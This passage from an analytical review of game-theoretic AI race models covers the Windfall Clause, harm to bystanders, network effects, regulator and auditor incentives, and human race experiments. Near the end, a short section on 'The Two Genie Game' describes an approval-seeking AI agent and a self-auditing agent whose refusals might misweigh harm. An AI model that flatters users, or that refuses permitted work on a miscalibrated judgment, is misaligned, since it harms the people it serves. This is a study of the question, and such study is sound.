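In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a different kind of advance commitment, the Windfall Clause, under which companies promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. The clause makes winning worth less, so that companies have less reason to cut corners, but it doesn't regulate how they develop AI.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model. Each company has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The company with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that destroys the prize for everyone. Enmity, e, measures how bad a rival's win is for a company, where 1 is as bad as a disaster. If companies know each other's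 capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the winner chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

If the winner donates half of the prize to causes that its rivals also value, losing is less bad for them. With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.8, the winner's safety is 0.25. If companies regard the donations as 20% as bad as a disaster, donating half of the prize raises the winner's safety to 0.45. Bova and colleagues find that companies benefit from joining in a wide range of conditions, and more often when the competition is more dangerous, and that companies rarely want to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals are.

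Bova and colleagues note that a Windfall Clause, a commitment to donate some or all of the prize, could also be added to Han and colleagues' race. In the short race, if developers place no value on the donations, the clause shrinks the prize equally for everyone and the threshold stays at 0.78. If they donate half of the prize and value each donated dollar at 50 cents, whoever donates it, the threshold falls to 0.67. It reaches the welfare threshold of 0.33 only if they donate everything and value the donations. The clause never causes over-regulation in this race, but a partial donation leaves part of the dilemma zone unsafe.

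Both schemes can depend on everyone joining. Bova and colleagues suggest a clause that takes effect only if all competitors have signed, so that no company makes concessions alone. The safety agreement has the same condition but adds a consequence for refusing, which is that the other developers stop taking precautions.

Han and colleagues argue that the Windfall Clause requires significant legal infrastructure, whereas ordinary contracts could enforce their safety agreements. This advantage looks smaller because their own scheme needs an international institution that can observe how carefully each developer works, which is harder to observe than profits. A stronger advantage of safety agreements is that the penalty applies during the race. The Windfall Clause collects from the winner afterwards, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such a windfall might be powerful enough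 to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

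## Do the results hold when accidents harm outsiders or developers differ?

Han and colleagues say that unsafe development in the innovation zone raises social welfare, but they define welfare as developers' average payoff. This measure counts customers only through the money they pay and leaves out everyone else. When a setback happens, the unsafe developer loses what it gained in the race, and no other loss is counted.

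The researchers assign the loss from a setback only to the developer who causes it because, they argue, a danger threatens its creator most. They accept that a setback could also affect competitors or society as a whole. The appendix to *To Regulate or Not* tests the effect on competitors by making them share the loss.

### When competitors share the loss

In this test, a setback still wipes out the unsafe developer's gains, but it also destroys a fraction γ of what its safe rival earned. At γ = 0 only the unsafe developer bears the loss, and at γ = 1 the safe rival loses everything too.

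In short races, the results hardly change. A safe developer facing an unsafe one loses the prize anyway, so an accident can only take away its round income. In the usual example with p_fo at 0.5, that income is 1.8 per round, compared with prize payoffs of 50 or more. The welfare threshold stays at 0.33 and the threshold for safety to spread at 0.77. Han and colleagues find the same with more than two developers.

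In a long race, where most of developers' earnings come from round income, sharing the loss makes unsafe development more common. Sharing doesn't change what the unsafe developer earns, but its safe rival earns less, so fewer developers copy the safe one. The table uses the appendix's formulas with b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, and assumes that nobody checks for violations.

| Fraction of the safe rival's earnings lost, γ | Developers earn more if all are safe, above | AS is risk-dominant above | CS is risk-dominant above |
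|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Han and colleagues count this as an improvement. When the loss is personal, the conditionally safe strategy CS spreads at risks between 0.25 and 0.50, even though developers would earn more by being unsafe. Shared losses remove this mismatch between the strategy that spreads and the one that earns more. Han and colleagues conclude that sharing the risk raises welfare in long races and reduces the need for regulation.

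That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the gap arises from a formula that leaves out the setback risk from CS's own unsafe rounds. For AS, sharing the loss makes matters worse by widening the range of risk in which safety would be beneficial but doesn't spread.

The reversed dilemma also persists at some parameter values. At a detection probability of 0.5 and a setback risk of 0.2, a safe developer facing an unsafe one averages 1.80 without shared losses and 1.44 with fully shared losses. The lower figure is still more than the 1.20 it would get by being unsafe too, so AS still displaces AU, even though developers would all earn 1.20 if they were all unsafe, rather than the 1 they earn when all are safe. Even with CS in the population, developers are unsafe only about a quarter of the time at β = 0.1, according to the formulas.

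The appendix leaves out the harm that unsafe developers do to each other. When both are unsafe, each still keeps its gains with probability 1 − p_r, whether or not its rival has a setback. If setbacks instead occur independently and either one ruins both developers, two unsafe developers keep their gains only with probability (1 − p_r)². In a short race at s = 1.5, the welfare threshold then falls from 0.33 to 0.18, and the threshold for safety to spread falls from 0.78 to 0.71. Precautions are therefore justified at a much lower risk, even if only developers' welfare counts.

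### When an accident harms people outside the race

Han and colleagues don't calculate what happens when a setback injures customers or bystanders, but their short-race payoffs need only one more term. Call such a setback an accident, and let it cost outsiders h times what a safe developer expects to earn when everyone is safe. With that safe payoff as the unit, an unsafe developer in an all-unsafe industry earns (1 − p_r)s on average and imposes an average cost of p_r × h on outsiders. Counting everyone, safety is better when

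1 > (1 − p_r)s − p_r × h, or p_r > (s − 1)/(s + h).

Setting h to zero brings back the original threshold, 1 − 1/s.

Payoffs in the model are per round, so h is too. In the usual example, a safe developer averages 50 per round from the prize, and an unsafe race lasts about 67 rounds. The second column of the table converts h into the total cost of one accident, for comparison with the prize of 10,000.

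| h | Cost of an accident to outsiders | Safety is better for everyone together above a risk of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | about 1,700 | 0.25 |
| 1 | about 3,300 | 0.20 |
| 3.5 | about 11,700 | 0.10 |
| 48.5 | about 162,000 | 0.01 |

If an accident does slightly more harm to outsiders than the prize is worth, the risk above which taking precautions is better falls from 33% to 10%. If the harm is about 16 times the value of the prize, precautions are better even at a risk just above 1%.

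Harm to outsiders doesn't change developers' behaviour, because developers don't bear it. Safety still spreads only above a risk of 0.78, so the dilemma zone grows downwards into the former innovation zone. At h = 3.5, the dilemma zone runs from 0.10 to 0.78.

Counting harm to outsiders changes which sanctions are beneficial. At a risk of 0.1, unsafe developers average 67.5 and safe ones 50, so Han and colleagues would call a sanction that makes everyone safe over-regulation. But unsafe development also harms outsiders by 5h per developer per round. At h = 3.5 this harm equals the 17.5 advantage of unsafe development, and above that the sanction is beneficial overall. At h = 48.5, unsafe development leaves developers and outsiders together about 175 worse off per developer per round than if nobody had raced.

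The advice to monitor less in some long races is even less robust. In the example where everyone would earn 1.2 by being unsafe and 1 by being safe, the setback risk is 0.2, so the advantage of being unsafe disappears once h reaches 1.

### The loophole in voluntary commitments

Voluntary commitments looked attractive because developers decline them when the risk is below 0.33, which is exactly where declining raises their earnings. Once accidents harm outsiders, developers can still decline at risks between the new threshold and 0.33, even though society would be better off if they committed.

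With a risk of 0.25 and h = 3.5, developers who refuse the agreement earn an average payoff of about 56, compared with 50 for those who honour it, so refusal spreads. Each developer who refuses also does an average of about 44 in harm to outsiders. After subtracting that harm, unsafe development yields 12.5, compared with 50 for safe development. A rule that binds everyone would prevent this loss, but a voluntary agreement does not, because developers can refuse it without breaking a promise.

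Making developers pay for the damage would, in principle, close the loophole. With full liability, a developer that refuses expects (1 − p_r)s − p_r × h. The same sum determines whether safety is better for everyone, so developers would join exactly when they should. Liability does less without an agreement, because a careful developer can still lose the prize to a careless one. At h = 3.5, safety then spreads only when the risk exceeds about 0.30, which is lower than the 0.78 needed without liability but still well above 0.10.

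Collecting the money would be difficult, though, because a developer that suffers a setback has by definition lost everything it gained in the race. It would have to pay from other assets or insurance, which are less likely to cover larger accidents.

A payment for joining avoids this difficulty because developers are paid before any accident happens. At h = 1, a payment of 10 per round puts the threshold for joining exactly where it should be, although the same payment is a mistake when only developers count. With a payment of 25, developers would gain nothing by refusing at any level of risk, since two committed developers would then get 75 each, as much as two unsafe developers get when setbacks never happen. An institution would still need penalties for false committers, who would otherwise collect the payment too.

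### Does the warning about over-regulation survive?

The innovation zone keeps most of its original size when accidents do little harm to outsiders. If an accident mostly destroys the money of a company's own investors, for example, h is close to zero. At h = 0.5, unsafe development is still better for everyone together at any risk below 0.25. A regulator that treated a race with little outside harm like one that endangered bystanders would give up these gains.

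Outsiders can also benefit from AI, and the basic model ignores this as well. Suppose that whenever a developer succeeds, its customers gain u times as much as it does, over and above what they pay. The threshold then becomes

p_r > (s − 1)/(s + h/(1 + u)).

If customers gain as much as developers (u = 1), the threshold at h = 3.5 rises from 0.10 to 0.15. Large benefits to users therefore weaken the case for precautions, but only in proportion, and they cannot justify a technology whose accidents do many times more harm than the good everyone gets from it.

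Recent economic models of AI races give catastrophe more weight but still count mainly the racers' losses. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that both lose all future profits if a disaster occurs. In this model, the firms will not race forever if the risk is high enough, because each fears for its own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they also took social losses into account.

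Gan likewise assumes that a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what every laboratory stands to gain. Gan's benchmark is the pace that would maximise the laboratories' joint payoff. Gan states that this isn't a social optimum, because it omits consumers' gains and any losses beyond the laboratories' own stakes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts the usual economic externality, which harms a third party, with its own assumption that the danger falls equally on all players.

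These models show how much racers would restrain themselves to protect their own interests. If bystanders have more to lose than the racers, the right amount of restraint is greater than that.

h is hard to measure. The cost of a product recall can be calculated, but a loss of public trust in AI may delay careful developers by years, and Han and colleagues list this effect among their model's omissions. For an accident that could kill a large part of humanity, h is so large by almost any measure that the innovation zone practically disappears. The disagreement is then about whether p_r is above zero.

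### When some developers have more competitors than others

In the basic model, every developer races against every other and has the same influence on the rest. Some real companies compete in many markets and are widely imitated, while others have one product and a couple of rivals. Theodor Cimpeanu and four colleagues, including Han, study these differences in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (*Scientific Reports*, 2022).

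They place developers on a network. Each developer races only against the developers it has links to, adds up its payoffs from all these races, and copies only its neighbours. The population contains just AS and AU. Cimpeanu and colleagues compare four main arrangements:

- a well-mixed population, in which everyone has a link to everyone else;
- a square grid, in which everyone has four neighbours;
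- a scale-free network of the BA type, in which most developers have few links and a handful, called hubs, have a great many;
- a scale-free network of the DMS type, which also has hubs, but in which a developer's neighbours tend to have links to one another as well.

The grid makes almost no difference. It slightly increases safety at the very top of the dilemma zone, and adding diagonal neighbours doesn't increase it further. Having only a few local rivals therefore isn't enough to solve the problem.

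In short races, safe development appears at much lower risks on scale-free networks, especially DMS networks, than in a well-mixed population. Unsafe play in the dilemma zone becomes less common but does not disappear, so Cimpeanu and colleagues still recommend governance there.

In long races, hubs mostly push the other way. Risk-taking becomes more common where it raises developers' earnings, which leaves little need to encourage it. But it also persists at some risks where developers would earn more by being safe. (Cimpeanu and colleagues are not consistent about this, since they also write, in the caption to their main results, that scale-free networks reduce unsafe behaviour under almost all conditions in both kinds of race.)

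The payoffs may explain why hubs favour safety in a short race. At a setback risk of 0.5, counting only the prize, two safe developers average 50 each, an unsafe developer averages 75 against a safe one, and two unsafe developers average 37.5 each. A small developer with four rivals can therefore earn at most 300 by being unsafe. A safe hub with 40 rivals earns more than that once seven of them are safe. Its small neighbours then start to copy it, which raises its total towards 2,000. An unsafe hub may begin with 3,000, but its neighbours copy it too and its total falls to 1,500, so the safe hub is ahead when the two compare results.

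A developer with many links can also stay unsafe when being safe would earn it more. In the long race that Cimpeanu and colleagues simulate at a risk of 0.3, a developer earns more by being safe whatever its rival does. But an unsafe hub with 40 links earns at least 27 per round, while a safe neighbour with four links earns at most about 8, so the hub has no reason to copy its neighbour.

Both effects depend on developers comparing total profits. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, the networks behave much like a well-mixed population, and inequality no longer substitutes for regulation. The division could mean that every link costs something to maintain, or that developers imitate companies with high returns per market instead of companies that are simply large.

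### Can a regulator target only the best-connected developers?

Cimpeanu and colleagues also make some developers always play SAFE, starting with the most connected. In the dilemma zone, at a risk of 0.5, safety across the population rises sharply as they convert the hubs. Converting the most connected medium-sized developers raises it less, and then it levels off. The effect is again strongest in DMS networks.

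In the innovation zone, at a risk of 0.1, the same intervention reduces unsafe play much more gradually, and developers outside the converted group mostly keep taking risks. A regulator that doesn't know the risk could therefore convert a few hubs, gain a lot if the risk is 0.5, and lose little if it is 0.1. None of the uniform sanctions on unsafe developers has this property at ordinary speeds.

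Long races are far more sensitive to converting hubs. Converting only the largest hub, one developer in a thousand, makes almost everyone safe in most simulations, even at a risk of 0.1, where developers would earn more by being unsafe. They lose modestly, since two safe developers average 1 each, compared with about 1.15 for two unsafe ones. If accidents also do substantial harm to outsiders, safety is better overall.

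The practical advice is to concentrate on developers that compete in many markets and that others imitate, even if they aren't the most technically advanced. In a short race, giving permanently safe developers extra money or speed doesn't make up for having too few of them. This is another limit on rewarding a chosen company in the hope that others will follow.

This advice applies only in part to the frontier AI industry, where a handful of leading laboratories all compete with one another. The simulations mostly involve about a thousand developers with an average of four links each. A group in which everyone is linked to everyone else has no hubs, so the well-mixed results fit the leading laboratories better. The targeting result is more relevant to the many companies that build products with AI.

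A hub can also run 40 races at once without slowing down in any, while a real company would have to divide its engineers and computing power among them.

Cimpeanu and colleagues go further and suggest making the network more unequal to reduce the tension of a race. They leave how to do this for later research, but mention changing who competes with whom and who has access to information. Such a policy would strengthen companies that are already dominant, and the model doesn't include the harm that a lack of competition does to customers.

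### When money also buys speed

Even in these networks, developers can go faster only by skipping precautions. A company with more computing power or better researchers might be both faster and safer than its rivals. The consequences then depend on whether its lead exceeds what a rival can gain by skipping precautions.

Suppose a rich developer is twice as fast as a poor one, moving at 2 when safe and 3 when unsafe, while the poor developer moves at 1 or 1.5. The rich developer then wins even if it is safe and the poor one is unsafe. At a setback risk of 0.6, it averages 200 per round from the prize by being safe and 120 by being unsafe, so it stays safe without any regulation. It is unsafe only when the risk is below 0.33, where finishing sooner is worth the risk.

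The poor developer can't win, but it may still skip precautions because doing so saves money and gets it more of the market in the meantime. With b = 4, c = 1 and no detection, skipping them leaves it better off at any risk below about 0.81. An industry with a safe leader can therefore still have accidents, which matter to outsiders even though they no longer affect who wins.

A small lead is more dangerous. In the table below, the rich developer moves at a speed of 1.2 when safe and 1.8 when unsafe. Each cell gives the two developers' average prize payoffs per round at a risk of 0.6, with the rich developer's first.

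| | Poor developer plays SAFE | Poor developer plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Rich developer plays SAFE** | 120, 0 | 0, 60 |
| **Rich developer plays UNSAFE** | 72, 0 | 72, 0 |

If both are safe, the poor developer always loses, so cutting corners can't leave it worse off. The rich developer must then cut corners too or lose the prize. Both end up unsafe, and the rich developer averages 72 instead of 120.

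The same lead also undermines the compliance zone. At a risk of 0.9, two equally fast developers both stay safe because switching to unsafe development would cut the switcher's payoff from 50 to 15. A slightly slower developer gets nothing from the prize when both are safe, so it would gain by switching for a payoff of 15.

Targeting the leader alone could then backfire. If a regulator makes only the rich leader play SAFE, the poor follower skips precautions and takes the prize whenever it avoids a setback. The regulator needs to restrain the follower too, but slowing every unsafe developer by slightly more than 0.3 is enough to keep a safe leader in front, compared with 0.5 when both are equally fast. This milder sanction also leaves some room for useful risk-taking, because the leader still prefers to be unsafe when the risk is below about 0.20.

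A voluntary agreement is harder to sustain between unequal developers. The leader gains from it at any risk above 0.33, but the follower expects to lose the race whether it joins or refuses. The follower can win only by joining and then cheating. The agreement would therefore need either a penalty strong enough to stop a cheating follower from winning or a share of the prize for a developer that keeps its promise and comes second.

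## What happens when regulators, auditors and users have their own incentives?

In the race models, the institution that imposes sanctions notices every offender, slows it without reducing its own payoff and never stops enforcing. A rival that punishes efficiently gains by winning the prize, but the models include no reason for the institution to keep doing its job. Real regulators have budgets to protect and private auditors have clients to please, so several later models, most of them by groups that include Han, treat the enforcer as another player who copies strategies that earn higher payoffs.

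### A regulator with no reason to enforce

*Trust AI Regulation?* models users, developers and regulators as separate populations, and each game is played by one member of each. The user decides whether to trust and adopt an AI system, the developer whether to build it safely, and the regulator whether to enforce the rules. Building safely and enforcing the rules both carry an extra cost. Each player tends to copy members of its own population with higher payoffs, following the same Fermi rule as in the race.

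The table gives the payoffs when the user adopts, using values from the paper's simulations. The user gains 4 from adopting a safe system, and any adoption brings the developer 4 in sales and the regulator 4 in funding. Precautions and enforcement cost 0.5 each. Under enforcement, an unsafe developer loses 1.5, and punishing it costs the regulator another 0.5.

| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
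|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | less than 4, perhaps below 0 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | less than 4, perhaps below 0 | 4 | 4 |

If the user refuses the system, the user gets nothing and the other two lose whatever they spent on precautions or enforcement.

Regulators receive their funding whether or not they enforce, so enforcing always leaves them worse off. They stop enforcing, and developers then stop taking precautions. Users adopt the unsafe systems if they still benefit from them, but refuse them if the systems are harmful.

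A larger penalty doesn't change this, because nobody imposes it. In the AI race model, stronger institutional sanctions reduced unsafe development more, but that result holds only if someone pays or pressures the institution to act.

### Rewarding regulators for each offender they catch

The obvious remedy is to pay regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch. Suppose the bounty is 2, which leaves 1.5 after the cost of punishing. If all users adopt, a regulator does better by enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Developers do better by being safe only while more than a third of regulators enforce.

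The result is a cycle. When regulators enforce, developers start acting safely. Regulators then find nobody to catch, so they stop enforcing, and developers become unsafe again. In the version of the model with very large populations, the equations imply that, averaged over a cycle, a third of developers are unsafe and a third of regulators enforce.

Doubling the penalty for unsafe developers from 1.5 to 3 leaves their average share at a third. Fewer regulators are needed to deter them at the higher penalty, so the average share of regulators who enforce falls to a sixth. Raising the bounty that regulators earn for catching unsafe developers to 5.5 reduces the average share of unsafe developers to a tenth. That share cannot fall to zero, because regulators who depend on bounties need some unsafe developers to catch.

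The bounty also depends on users adopting AI. In the finite-population simulations, users never come to trust AI if unsafe systems harm them, so regulators have no cases to earn a bounty from.

### Why regulators need users who watch them

The other remedy in *Trust AI Regulation?* works through the regulator's funding. If users know each regulator's reputation and adopt only when it enforces the rules, a regulator that doesn't enforce loses the payoff of 4 it would get from adoption. Even when facing a safe developer, it gets 3.5 by enforcing and nothing by not enforcing, so it keeps enforcing. The threat of the penalty therefore stays in place, and developers stay safe.

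Conditional users can also appear without losing anything at first, because when every regulator is lax they never adopt and earn zero, the same as users who never trust AI. A developer that committed to safety likewise lost nothing at first among honest risk-takers. Once more than one user in seven is conditional, regulators earn more by enforcing than by being lax, even if every developer is unsafe and there is no bounty.

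This works only if enforcement costs less than the funding it protects. At a cost of 0.5, the simulations reach trust, enforcement and safe development at every bounty size, whether unsafe AI is harmful or mildly useful. At a cost of 5, a regulator that enforces against a safe developer gets a payoff of −1, so it does better by giving up its funding. If unsafe AI is still somewhat useful to users, conditional trust can then make them worse off, because they mostly go without AI they would have adopted had they not considered the regulator.

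### Paying private regulators to keep looking

Governments could also reward regulators financially for deterring offences. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this incentive in regulatory markets, which Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. In such a market, the government sets safety targets and requires AI companies to hire private regulators, which check whether the companies meet the targets.

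A private regulator can be thorough or lax. In the main example, a thorough regulator detects an unsafe company 60% of the time and earns 1 less than a lax one, which detects nothing. Companies see which kind they face before deciding whether to be safe. They then compete in the short race for a prize. The other models in this section don't include a race.

Bova and colleagues compare three ways for the government to pay:

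- A flat payment goes to every regulator.
- A bounty goes only to regulators that catch an unsafe company.
- A vigilant incentive goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from any that missed an unsafe company.

The table gives a regulator's earnings when the payment is 1.2. The first number in each cell is for a thorough regulator and the second for a lax one.

| Companies are | Flat payment | Bounty | Vigilant incentive |
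|---|---|---|---|
| always safe | 0.2 or 1.2 | −1 or 0 | 0.2 or 1.2 |
| always unsafe | 0.2 or 1.2 | −0.28 or 0 | −0.57 or 0 |
| safe only under a thorough regulator | 0.2 or 1.2 | −1 or 0 | 0.2 or 0 |

A regulator benefits from being thorough in only one cell, at the bottom right, but this is the situation that matters most. At a setback risk of 0.6 and the usual speed advantage of 1.5, companies learn to be safe only when the regulator is thorough. Under a lax regulator, they face the basic race and prefer to be unsafe. Under a thorough one, an unsafe company averages about 44 from the prize against a safe rival, compared with 50 if it were safe. Against an unsafe rival, it averages about 19, compared with 40 if it were safe.

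The flat payment fails because thorough and lax regulators receive the same amount. The bounty fails because a thorough regulator deters the offences it would be paid to catch. Raising the bounty above about 1.7 would make thoroughness profitable while companies were unsafe under either kind of regulator, but only until the companies adapted. The vigilant incentive works because a lax regulator loses the payment when its companies are unsafe, while a thorough one keeps it when its companies are safe. If lax regulators detect nothing, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough, which is 1 here.

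Under conditional trust, users adopt AI only when regulators are effective. This works because their adoption funds those regulators for keeping developers safe, whether or not they catch any unsafe developers.

The vigilant incentive still has a weakness, shown in the top row of the table. If companies become safe out of habit, a lax regulator keeps the whole payment because there are no offences for it to miss. Regulators then become lax, and unsafe companies can return. Bova and colleagues find that many, but not all, regulators become thorough in the dilemma zone.

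### Can a regulatory market avoid over-regulation?

In the middle row of the table, where companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does, a thorough regulator on vigilant pay loses money. This is useful in the innovation zone, where companies earn more by being unsafe, because regulators there stop being thorough and companies continue without interference. A government inspectorate with the same detection rate would remove unsafe development from the whole dilemma zone but also keep slowing companies in the innovation zone. Bova and colleagues find that this causes a much larger loss of welfare.

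However, if the payment in this example exceeded about 2.8, regulators would gain by being thorough even among companies they couldn't deter, and the over-regulation would return. Bova and colleagues consider larger payments acceptable when accidents do enough harm to outsiders, because slowing companies is then less of a loss.

The model by Bova and colleagues also qualifies an earlier result. When an institution slowed every unsafe developer by a fixed amount, no sanction at ordinary speeds could make safety spread at exactly the level of risk where it became worthwhile. In the newer model, the regulator misses some offenders, and a company it catches slows to half the safe speed but still has a one in three chance of beating a safe rival. Incentives therefore change gradually with the detection rate. Counting only the prize, the payoff formulas show that safety starts to spread at the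 same level of risk where it becomes worthwhile if the detection rate is about 0.61, whatever the speed advantage. Bova and colleagues also settle on about 0.6.

Regulators can't simply choose their detection rate, because it depends on how hard it is to find faults in new AI systems. The government could soften the penalty if regulators detected too much, but more funding might not help if they detected too little.

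The scheme also shifts part of the enforcement problem to the government, which must find out which offences its regulators missed. The model assumes that it always does. If it discovered only half of them, a lax regulator would keep half of its payment on average, so the payment would have to exceed 2 for being thorough to be more profitable. Bova and colleagues say that governments would need to monitor AI companies independently, but they don't model what would make a government do so.

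Private regulators could also enforce voluntary safety agreements, making them more credible because breaches would be easier to detect. Bova and colleagues suggest combining private regulation with voluntary agreements, but warn that agreements can't replace government targets when accidents harm outsiders.

### Journalists and other commentators

Conditional trust depends on users knowing which regulators are effective. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add a fourth population of commentators, such as journalists, who advise users whether to adopt. A commentator can pay to investigate and give correct advice, or save the money and guess. Correct advice improves its reputation and wrong advice damages it. If all users follow the advice, investigating pays when

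cost of investigating < chance that a guess is wrong × (gain from being right + loss from being wrong).

In one example, guesses are wrong half the time and the gain and loss are 1 each, so investigating is worthwhile if it costs less than 1. If it cost 5, the gain and loss would have to total more than 10. At a cost of 0.5, commentators gain by investigating only if more than half of users follow their advice.

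In the first version of the model, commentators investigate developers. An unsafe developer then sells nothing, while a safe one earns 3.5, so developers become safe even if no regulator enforces the rules. Balabanova and colleagues describe this as "soft" regulation. With nobody to catch, regulators stop enforcing, which leaves no backup if the reporting gets worse. When commentators guess instead of investigating, they recommend safe and unsafe products equally often. A safe developer then earns 1.5 on average, less than the 2 an unsafe one earns.

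In the second version, commentators investigate regulators, and users adopt only if the regulator enforces. Universal cooperation is stable if and only if commentators gain from investigating, enforcement costs less than the regulator's funding, and precautions cost less than the penalty for skipping them. For example, raising the cost of enforcement to 5 makes cooperation unstable even if the reporting is perfect.

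Investigating developers therefore looks more reliable, since it works without a regulator. But an investigation costs the same in both versions. In practice, a journalist may be able to find out how many inspectors a regulator employs, while testing an advanced AI system takes computing power and specialists. *Trust AI Regulation?* describes the cost of such testing as a problem even for professional evaluators.

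When investigating is expensive and commentators have little reputation at stake, factual reporting collapses in both versions and unsafe development increases. If unsafe AI is still slightly useful to users, they keep following uninformed advice. If it harms them, there is a stable state in which no user adopts AI and every developer is unsafe.

### When users check for themselves

In the models so far, users meet a developer once. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) has the same user and developer interact for ten rounds, and defines trust as checking less often. The developer is either safe or unsafe throughout. Some users always adopt without checking, and some never adopt. Others check every round and stop adopting after an unsafe one. Two further strategies also start by checking every round, but one checks less often after a run of safe rounds and the other after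 a run of unsafe rounds. The penalty for unsafe developers is fixed, so the model doesn't cover who would enforce it.

If adoption is worth 4 to a developer and precautions reduce its payoff by 0.5, a safe developer averages 3.5 per round. An unsafe developer whose user never checks averages 4 minus the penalty, so it would do better by being safe only if the penalty exceeds 0.5. If the user checks, the unsafe developer sells once in ten rounds and averages at most 0.4, so it would do better by being safe even without a penalty.

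Longer relationships make checking a stronger deterrent, because an unsafe developer has more future sales to lose. (Bashir and colleagues write that unsafe development stays attractive in longer relationships unless penalties grow with them, but their own formula gives the opposite result against users who check.)

Users who check a safe developer waste money, so they do worse than users who never check. Checking therefore declines, and unsafe developers return if the penalty is too small. Bashir and colleagues simulate this with a penalty of 0.1. When checking is cheap, developers settle on being safe. At a cost of 0.5 per check, safety rises and falls in cycles, and at a cost of 1, users stop using AI and developers stay unsafe.

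Checking occasionally is a compromise. A user who checks the first three rounds and then a quarter of the rest makes a little less than half as many checks as one who always checks.

A penalty above 0.5 can keep developers building AI safely when nobody checks. But if unsafe AI harms users, the penalty alone can't bring them back once they have stopped using AI. In this model, a developer without customers pays no penalty and would only lose money by taking precautions.

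*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) leaves out outside sanctions and rewards. An AI agent that audits its own actions for harm competes for users with one that seeks their approval. The self-auditing agent sometimes refuses or changes a request, which makes it less useful to the person asking but reduces harm to the community. Users talk to one another and occasionally switch to the agent that seems better.

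Under certain conditions on how readily users respond to shared experience, the audited agent almost certainly takes over once its adoption passes a critical level. Below that level, users drift back to the approval-seeking agent. A temporary reward for adopting the audited agent might therefore be enough if it raises adoption past that level.

But the takeover is permanent, so if the audit weighs harms differently from the community or overlooks harm that appears later, the community can be stuck with an agent that leaves it worse off. Private regulators on vigilant pay would at least lose money for a bad audit. In the model, users also become more aware as more of them adopt the audited agent, while the record of past harm doesn't directly affect their choice. The model therefore gives little evidence that bad experiences alone would push a community past the critical level.

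### How much of this carries over to a race?

Of these games, only the model of regulatory markets has a prize for finishing first. In the three-party game, a developer saves 0.5 by skipping precautions, so a penalty of 1.5 is more than enough to offset the gain. In the short race, at a setback risk of 0.6, an unsafe developer gains 10 per round from the prize against a safe rival and 30 against an unsafe one. A fine would have to exceed 20 per round to make safety risk-dominant, even though precautions cost only 1. A regulator with every reason to enforce could still fail if its penalties were too small to offset the gain from the prize.

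Users can refuse unsafe products, but this has a similar limit. Detection in the race model already represents their refusal, so refusing could work well in a long race but would do little in a short one. In a short race, users would have more influence by making a regulator's funding depend on its performance, provided the regulator could slow developers down.

Users in these games also act only in their own interest. If unsafe AI benefits them, they may adopt it even when its accidents injure other people, so their pressure on regulators won't reliably protect bystanders.

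In the model from *Trust AI Regulation?*, developers can't move to a country with weaker rules, and users can't choose between competing products. The paper lists both as subjects for later work. Bova and colleagues point out that their results assume regulators affect all companies equally, which would not be true if countries set different requirements.

The paper also leaves bribery and other forms of regulatory capture out of its model, although it warns that a company racing for a large prize could offer a regulator more than the government does. In its example, the prize is worth 100 per round and the government pays the regulator 1.2. If both amounts are in the same currency, a company could outbid the government with less than 2% of the prize.

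## Do people and language models behave as the models assume?

The race models assume that developers respond to payoffs by copying whoever earns more. People played a version of the race in experiments in 2024 and 2025, and language models played it later. The theory predicts an almost complete switch to safe development once the risk of a setback is high enough. People did not make this switch, and the language models differed so much from one another that no single prediction fits them.

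### A race between two people

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies. The main analysis covers 338 people, because many of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. In each round, both players chose SAFE or UNSAFE at the same time and then saw each other's choice. The speeds (1 for SAFE and 1.5 for UNSAFE) and the round payoffs were the same as in the basic race with no detection.

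A race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds the winner had played UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each pair played a single race with one of these maximums.

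The table gives the average total for players who never change their action.

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE against SAFE | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| SAFE against UNSAFE | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| UNSAFE against SAFE | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| UNSAFE against UNSAFE | 61 | 27 | 7 |

Both players stop at the same time, so going faster doesn't let a player finish early. This removes most of the innovation zone, because two unsafe players now do better than two safe ones only when the maximum risk is below 13%. By the risk-dominance test, safety should spread when the maximum risk is above about 66%. The three risk levels therefore fall in the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones.

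### Neither registered prediction held

Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would play SAFE more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. From the second round on, people chose UNSAFE about 56% of the time at both levels. The reported effect size implies a margin of error of less than 10 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small difference but not a large one. The evolutionary model predicts a very large difference when developers copy success closely. In the reconstruction in *Humans Are More Diverse*, UNSAFE play falls from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%.

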